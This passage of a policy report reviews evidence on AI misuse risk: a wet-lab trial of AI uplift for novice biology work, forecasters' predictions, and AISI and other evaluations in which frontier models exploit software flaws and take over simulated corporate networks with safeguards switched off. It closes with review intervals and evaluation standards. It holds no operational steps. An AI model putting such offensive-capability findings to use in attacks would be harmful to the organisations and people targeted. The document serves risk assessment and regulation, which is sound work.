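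Other evidence from the trial suggests that practical experience matters. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It considers the basic skills more relevant to misuse, and therefore regards inexperience as weak protection. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture,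 which specialists had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five participants in either group managed cloning or virus production, which gives some support to the view that laboratory work is a serious barrier.

### What forecasters expected

The result was much lower than most specialists had predicted. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

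| Share completing all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. With so few people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant. Still, the virologists' high expectations for novices without AI are notable because the virologists knew the work best. They may have underestimated how hard the tasks are for someone who has never done them.

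The trial contradicts the forecast for the AI group. A completion rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people finishing instead of four, and a standard calculation from four successes out of 77 gives a plausible range of about 1% to 13%. However, the trial is consistent with the forecast of AI's relative effect, because the forecast increase from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which lies within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial can't establish how far they overestimated the help that AI gives.

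Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters treated the result as mildly reassuring, and a change of this size is sensible for one small trial.

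### From the laboratory to an attack

The Active Site trial is much closer to real misuse than a written exam, but its tasks are still proxies. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. The cloning was simpler than it often is in practice, and the harmless virus is generally easier to make than influenza. Someone who completed all the tasks might therefore be unable to make a dangerous virus, and carrying out an attack would take more than making one.

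Other features of the trial could make it understate the danger. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home. They had four hours of training in using AI. Photographs might have helped the models work out what had gone wrong, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A determined attacker could take months, work with others and become skilled at using AI. METR, whose post draws on experience helping to run the trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

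The forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to go with only about twice the risk of a large outbreak. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a trial in which 25% of AI users and 5% of internet users finished, their median estimate of that risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are judgements about an event nobody has measured, but they show that informed people think much depends on other factors, such as motive and access to materials.

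A trial of novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, AI improved experts' answers more than students', but neither improvement was statistically significant. Anthropic has since reported a significant benefit for biologists with PhDs on written plans for catastrophic scenarios. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, these biologists earned 64% of the marks with AI and 37% with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. By mid-2026 researchers had published at least 11 trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks, but none seems to have measured how much AI helps trained scientists in the laboratory.

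### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial on this scale for 2026 models. Cost is part of the reason, but METR sees a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle, because the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than its $2.9 million estimate for LAB-Bench, a well-known written benchmark.

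Most of the evidence about newer models comes from computer-based tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model was highly capable on biology benchmarks but not a distinct step up from earlier models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the same model could carry out by itself. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning DNA experiments, states that it does not measure whether a model improves results in a real laboratory.

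Some recent benchmarks are designed to reflect more of the difficulty of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that older tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. OpenAI's test instead uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point of a decision and asked what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents usually interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the original laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that would also have worked.

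These results agree with earlier research on AI systems that plan and run experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in which a model's ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

Success on computer-based tasks sometimes carries over to the laboratory. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini, which had done well on a computer-based version of the task, programmed a real laboratory robot to assemble DNA. A human assistant supplied photographs and passed error messages back to the model. All three runs succeeded. The robot did the precise manual work that novices find difficult, so automation may narrow the gap between written and practical ability. SecureBio cautions that this was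 a small part of what an attacker would need to do and that many other barriers remain.

Forecasters expect slow progress among novices. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of AI users would finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and the same could happen in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

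Developers sometimes read too much into their own null results. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using Reflection's Beam model and others using a competing model, Kimi K3. One Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's combined score. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A comparison between two AI models can't show whether either one lets novices do better than they would without AI. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

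## How quickly a result goes out of date

Repeating the Active Site trial with a 2026 model would take months, but researchers can often run an old hacking test on a new model within days, so hacking has the clearest record of how quickly results go out of date. Since 2024, claims that AI could not carry out a particular kind of attack have often stopped being true within a year. Findings about what AI can do have held up better, and smaller, cheaper models have tended to gain the same abilities.

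### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

After a software maker announces a security flaw and publishes a fix, many users are slow to install the fix, so attackers can still exploit the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested whether language models could exploit such flaws without human help. They gave ten models public descriptions of 15 real flaws, web search and other tools, and let them attack copies of the software in an isolated environment.

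GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, exploited none. Without GPT-4, Fang and colleagues would have had a null result across nine models, which a lawmaker could easily have taken as proof that language models couldn't exploit real flaws. That conclusion would have been wrong on the day of publication, because GPT-4 was already on sale. Testing the nine weaker models on 100 more flaws would have made the null result look firmer without revealing anything about GPT-4. Most papers in the *Frontier Lag* audit left out the best model available.

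The study also had a reassuring result. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them. A reader in 2024 could reasonably conclude from this that AI was much better at exploiting known flaws than at finding them.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the conclusions of Fang and colleagues and called the 15 public flaws in their test a small data set. GPT-4's success on 13 of the 15 (87%) is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Fang and colleagues also left out closed-source software and any flaws they couldn't reproduce, so GPT-4 might have done worse on a more representative sample.

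The setup also makes the 87% figure harder to interpret. GPT-4 could search the web, so some of its successes may have come from finding published instructions, although Fang and colleagues note that many public descriptions of flaws don't include such instructions. The 87% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time, which matters more if a first failure would raise an alarm.

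The zeros should also be treated with some caution, because better elicitation might have got a few successes out of the weaker models. All ten models ran in the same simple 91-line agent, and the weaker ones seemed much worse at using its tools.

Two years later, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still reported the 87% and the zeros in the present tense, but omitted the number of flaws, the five attempts and the drop to 7%. It also reported that commercial scanning tools had scored zero, although Fang and colleagues had tested open-source ones.

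By then, frontier models could do considerably more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working by itself, built eight working attacks from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. In a 2020 analysis that Anthropic cites, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Mythos Preview's 44% success rate is lower than the rate in the 2024 study, but this doesn't show that AI became worse at hacking, because the tests were different and Firefox is a much harder target than most of the software in the 2024 study.

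### Test networks in 2026

The AI Security Institute measures longer attacks by having models try to take over simulated computer networks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the frontier models of 2025 still struggled with this, and that on one network, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

That assessment was out of date by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). This simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had beaten Cooling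 Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, but a newer version of Mythos Preview later did (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

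| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

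The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but different results, so a study should state which version it tested. Each version had only ten runs, so the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance. A researcher with access only to Sol would have reported that AI could not break into this network, and a researcher without GPT-4 would have reported a similar failure in 2024.

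AISI itself did not expect progress to be so fast, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Tests of shorter tasks had shown a much smaller gap between the models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. A difference of six percentage points can determine whether a long attack succeeds when every step has to work. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A model would complete 32 steps about 14% of the time at 94% per step, and about 72% of the time at 99%.

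Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it helps explain how steady progress on short tasks can suddenly turn total failure on a long task into regular success. A test that reports only complete successes gives little warning of this change. Counting the steps a model completed before it got stuck, as AISI does for The Last Ones, gives more warning.

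Costs also change quickly. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but the median successful run cost $429 with the first and $168 with the second. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. A risk assessment based on GPT-6 Astra's costs would therefore have been out of date one model later.

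Headlines made the attack sound even faster. The five hours in the title of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is about a third of the median time and presumably refers to the fastest run.

### How far the December result applies to real networks

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures ability, not what a customer could do with the public product. The safeguards also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A study of Sol would now understate what OpenAI's models can do and overstate how easy they are to jailbreak.

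The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI to respond to alarms. In a real company, defenders would have had hours to notice a typical attack. AISI did not test active defence, so how much it would have helped is uncertain. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol, so the skill most relevant to an actively defended network had barely improved. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

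A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer computers, so the result is weaker evidence that they could carry out the whole attack from outside. If all three models had this advantage, the result is still good evidence of progress, because Sol failed even with it.

Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. But the network also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old equipment that many companies have. Zero Energy did not include the cloud services that most organisations rely on, so it differed from a typical network in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. According to Zorz, AISI also thinks that better software around the models,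 a larger budget or a human guiding the attack could improve the results.

Lawmakers can reasonably conclude that some current models can take over a fairly well-secured network when nobody is watching, but the result doesn't show what share of real companies the models could break into. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, treated the result as important enough to act on. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

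The 2024 study also found that GPT-4 rarely managed to exploit a flaw without a description of it. That result is no longer reassuring after the December test, in which the Astra models found a way through a network where nobody had deliberately left one. The study's more alarming finding, that a model could exploit known flaws, has held up much better.

Tests also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the model may have come across the older ones in its training data. Either way, the perfect score no longer helps distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A lawmaker who saw only that score would overestimate how reliably the model can exploit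 new flaws.

### When old results become relevant again

A result on an old frontier model can regain its importance when small models acquire the same ability. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models, averaging each model's scores on six tests of general ability. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. If a dangerous ability that needed a 70-billion-parameter model followed the same trend, a model with about 7 billion parameters would be enough a year later.

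That is a big assumption, because the six tests cover skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, not misuse, and 35% is well below the top score on the list, 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. The method could also exaggerate the trend. For each date, Puri took the models that beat the target score and used the size that a quarter of them fell below. That size could drop because people submitted more small models, even if the smallest capable model had not changed. Puri found similar trends on each of the six tests, which makes it less likely that one unusual test produced the result but doesn't rule out the other problems.

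Puri also simulated the computing power needed for misuse such as disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and targeted scam emails. Nearly all the simulated campaigns could run on consumer hardware using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. But the simulation assumed that models of this size were good enough for these tasks, which Puri accepts nobody has fully proved. There is some direct evidence for persuasion, where AISI found that small open models trained to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones.

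The gap between the best open-weight models and the closed frontier gives another estimate of how soon an ability will spread. AISI's 2025 estimate of this gap was four to eight months. The lower figure came from an index of general ability, and the higher one came from a test based on how long tasks take a person.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a newer estimate from July 2026, covers only hacking. It puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was released five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on the short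 tasks, but did worse than the still older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

In both AISI estimates, open models were further behind the frontier on longer tasks. Studies of short tasks may therefore make the gap look smaller than it would be in a complete attack. However, AISI treats its results on the longer network tasks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them than short tasks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

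If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model as good at hacking as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. One as good as the Astra models would follow by about July 2027 at the latest. AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of April 2026, so these dates are more useful for planning than as forecasts.

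The gap also changes how lawmakers should interpret tests without safeguards, such as the December one. People can realistically use open-weight models without safeguards, so testing a closed model without safeguards can indicate what anyone may be able to do with an open model some months later. The same task may also cost less by then. At the prices AISI used, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

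Reports of actual attacks show a similar pattern. In September 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was out of date two months later, when Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen a marked increase since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

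AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. These attacks are closer to those in the 2024 study, in which a model exploited flaws that defenders already knew about, than to the Zero Energy test. The study's 87% figure is no longer a useful estimate of what the best models can do, but the kind of misuse it demonstrated later became common.

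### Setting review dates

A law that relies on test results needs a way to replace them, and the right interval depends on the kind of finding. The intervals in this table are suggestions based on the hacking evidence. Other kinds of misuse may change more slowly.

| Finding | What makes it expire | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| No model can do this | A stronger model or better elicitation | With each major frontier release, and at least every six months |
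| This product's safeguards stop this attack | A product update or a new jailbreak | With each update, and whenever someone reports a new jailbreak |
| Only closed models can do this | Progress in open-weight models | Within four months of a closed model's first success |
| This open-weight model can do this | Nothing, while copies remain, though better defences may reduce the harm | Yearly, to check the defences |

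The six-month limit follows from the pace of progress. AISI estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of hacking tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, tasks become about 1.7 times as long after six months, 2.8 times after a year and eight times after two years. A law reviewed every two years could therefore rely on tests of models that handled tasks only an eighth as long as current models can. AISI describes eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace may have been faster. Pannu also proposed a maximum interval of six months for biological models.

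Reviews on fixed dates aren't enough by themselves. A review in March 2026 would have found that no model could complete AISI's small test network, and that finding would have been out of date within weeks. Lawmakers could also require a review whenever a model passes a test that all earlier models failed. The responsible agency would need the power to update its findings without a new law, although the legislature could keep control over major new restrictions.

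Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. If an exemption depends on models having failed a test, it should lapse unless someone repeats the test on current models, because such results go out of date quickly. Critics could object that this favours regulation, since exemptions would end by default while restrictions stayed. Lawmakers could address this by giving restrictions an end date too, after which the agency would have to show that the models still add risk. Restrictions could run longer than exemptions, because a demonstrated ability doesn't disappear when stronger models arrive.

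Repeating a test is often cheap compared with creating one. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, at a median of $168 each, would cost roughly $2,000 in model use, not counting staff and equipment. But AISI had to build harder networks after Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, and any agency with the same task would have to fund new tests as well as repeated ones.

Thresholds based on a model's size or computing power also need review, because capable models keep getting smaller. Lowering them is not an easy solution, because Puri found that ordinary uses of AI in business and research, such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the simulated misuse campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt legitimate work, so reviewers may need to replace computing power with a measure of what a model can do.

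For an open-weight model, the most important review has to happen before release. Governments have shown they can test this early. In July 2026, the British and American AI institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) about a week before the model's weights were due to become public.

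## What standards a policy-relevant misuse study should meet

Regular reviews help only if the original researchers reported enough for others to repeat their tests and see which systems the results cover. For instance, nobody could exactly repeat the 2023 MIT classroom exercise because the paper attributes most of its findings to "the chatbots" rather than to particular models.

Several standards now address problems like this. The European Union has an official code, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, and researchers have written two reporting checklists, STREAM and VERSIO-AI. VERSIO-AI is mainly for academic papers, while the other three concern companies that test their own models.

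### How the EU defines a rigorous test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks these models create. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

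Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. As The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the Commission can fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts who led the drafting assumed the safety obligations would apply to only about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Academic researchers don't have to follow the Code, but its definitions are useful for judging their work too.

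The Code requires tests to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". Testers can support this with large enough samples, by ruling out other explanations and by repeating the test under different conditions.
- External validity means that the results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Testers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
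- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can support this through independent replication, or by securely giving its test materials to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The MIT exercise would fall short on all three because it had no comparison group, did not test the answers in practice and gave little detail about which model produced them. The randomised Active Site laboratory trial does much better. The Code also lists measuring statistical power as a sign of internal validity. Hong and colleagues measured it, although it was low.

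The Code's definition of external validity covers how the tested model behaves outside the test, not how a different model would behave. Even a flawless test of GPT-4 could meet the definition and still reveal little about a model released three years later. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to revise their risk reports when new developments materially undermine a test's external validity. They must also revise the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

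The rules on elicitation would address another common weakness. They require testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the kind of tools it would have in expected use. A company couldn't type single questions into a chat window and treat the answers as a measure of what an attacker could do with an AI agent.

Companies must also compare a model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when fully elicited. This separates the model's ability from the strength of its safeguards, which many published success rates combine. Companies must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials reading them might notice problems that a success rate doesn't show, such as the joke headline that one automated method counted as a successful attack.

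### Inferring one model's risk from another's

The Code also has a rule for using what a company knows about one model to judge another. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model, the company can skip some requirements.

The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The company must know enough about how the model works and what protects it, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company then compares the two models for each type of risk:

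1. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause the harm, and finds none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. It runs relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, and the new model scores no higher on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, for example in their abilities or safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.
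4. It leaves a wide enough safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

A company whose model passes doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access to the model. Passing therefore removes some of the checks that might reveal a mistake.

The hacking results from 2026 show how easily the second step could go wrong. Suppose a company used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference model for GPT-6 Astra. Someone could dismiss Astra's lead of six percentage points on short network attack tasks as minor, although only Astra could take over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Lightweight benchmarks tend to consist of short tasks, so they are likely to miss such jumps. The company would have to catch the problem in the third step or with its safety margin.

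Small increases could also accumulate. A model that passes can become a reference model after completing its own assessment, so a company could compare each new model with a slightly more capable reference than the last. Marginal-risk studies have the same problem when researchers keep updating the baseline.

Under the rule, a company can use evidence about one model to infer that another is acceptably safe only if the first is at least as capable. A null result on an old model is therefore no reassurance about a stronger one.

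An academic could carry out the first two steps of this test, because researchers can describe risk scenarios and run public benchmarks on most models. The reference model is a bigger obstacle. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about other models if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. An academic has none of this for a closed model, and for an open-weight model has the parameters but often knows little about the training data.

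The third step also works poorly for outsiders, because people who know little about two models will know of few differences between them and so pass it more easily. The safety margin should compensate for this, but the Code doesn't specify how wide it should be. An academic could use the steps as a checklist but couldn't credibly claim that one closed model is as safe as another.

Under other parts of the Code, companies that sign must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This might remove some of the obstacles that push academics towards small models, although the companies set the criteria for selecting evaluators and the Code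 doesn't define "adequate".

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different solution, in which large AI companies release small "analog" versions of their biggest closed models. Each analog would be trained in a similar way to the large model and distilled from it, which means it learns from the large model's outputs. Academics could then study a small model with a known relationship to a frontier model, which is a much better starting point than an unrelated 7-billion-parameter model. But an analog would be less capable by design and would lack the full product's filters and account monitoring, so researchers would still need to show that a particular finding applies to the frontier model.

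Researchers who find a danger in a weak model could reverse the EU's test. They would have to show that the same misuse scenario applies to the stronger model, that the stronger model scores at least as high on relevant benchmarks, and that they know of no difference between the models likely to lower the risk. This reversed test has no official standing, but it makes the inference from the weaker model to the stronger one explicit.

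A 2023 study found that a version of Llama 2 without safeguards could supply missing information about how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Today's leading open-weight models are much more capable, and users can still remove their safeguards, so the finding probably applies to them unless the developers filtered the relevant material out of the training data. This reasoning doesn't extend to a closed product with strong safeguards, which researchers would have to test directly.

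### NIST's guidance and two reporting checklists

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance for developers, recommends studying "proxy models" before building a new model. These are models already in use that are likely to have similar abilities. It also recommends considering evidence from much weaker models. If one of those poses a misuse risk, the developer should "prioritize measuring for that risk" in the new model. On this approach, a demonstration on a weak model is a reason to test the stronger one but can't replace that test.

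NIST would also have developers state how uncertain such an inference is, given the differences between the models and the quality of the tests on the older one. After release, they should compare their predictions with what happened. Few of the early demonstrations included predictions specific enough to check this way, although Esvelt's forecast of two to five years is an exception.

The guidance covers only marginal risk, so applying it would reveal that the MIT and Llama 2 studies lack a baseline. But it allows developers to count existing AI models among the tools attackers already have, so the baseline could keep rising.

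NIST also recommends that the proxy task a red team attempts be at least as easy as causing the real harm, so that a well-resourced team's failure is reassuring. It cautions that cheap benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. This may have happened with the online and laboratory trials of novices in 2025.

The guidance's main gap is that it covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. This leaves out specialised software, such as the program in the 2022 chemistry experiment, and the 7-billion-parameter models common in academic research. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models.

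The two checklists are about reporting. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological dangers, including what the tests cover, how it ran them and how the results affected its decisions. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM to compare three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

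Applying STREAM would show when a company has announced a reassuring benchmark score without enough detail for an outsider to judge it. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, so it wasn't designed for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist based on the settings that can affect a model's performance. Medical researchers already have checklists for clinical trials and for models that predict disease, but these don't cover the most common type of AI study, in which researchers try an ordinary commercial model on a practical task. VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, which they opened for 60 days of public comment. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants.

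Gringras and Salahshoor accept that the checklist can assess only what researchers report. It can't show whether a result would have been different with settings that they left out. A team could also report a poor choice, such as testing a 2023 model without tools, but readers would then know not to apply the result to current AI agents. Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a free online tool, FrontierLag, that audits a paper when someone enters its identifier. A legislative aide could use it before citing a study.

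The following table compares the four standards.

| Standard | Who would use it | Problems it would catch | Problems it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developers of the most advanced models that have signed | Weak elicitation, small samples, results that newer developments have undermined | Flaws in academic studies, which it doesn't cover |
| NIST draft | Developers of large models, voluntarily | No baseline, or a proxy task harder than the real harm | Misuse of small or specialised models |
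| STREAM | Developers that report chemical and biological benchmarks | Missing details about methods | A poor test that the developer describes fully |
| VERSIO-AI | Academics, journals and funders | Unnamed models and missing settings | An outdated model that the researchers report openly |

None of these standards would be enough alone. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds a recommendation that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the situations it is meant to inform. The senators who cited the MIT paper would have found it harder to overlook its limits if it had opened with a statement that the exercise was meant to identify questions for further research.

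### What three state laws require from developers

US state laws give lawmakers another source of evidence by making companies disclose information about current models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). It also requires transparency reports and protects whistleblowers (*TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, Future of Privacy Forum, 2025).

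Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

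The quality of this evidence will depend heavily on the companies' own frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements. They graded 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to assess what each commits the company to. A company with a vague framework could publish it, follow it and still test its models poorly. The Illinois audits may help, but an auditor who only checks whether a company kept its commitments won't find much wrong if the company committed to little.

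Incident reports describe what people did with a released model, so nobody has to extrapolate from an older model or a proxy task. But they appear only after something has gone wrong, so they can't provide warning of a harm that hasn't happened yet.

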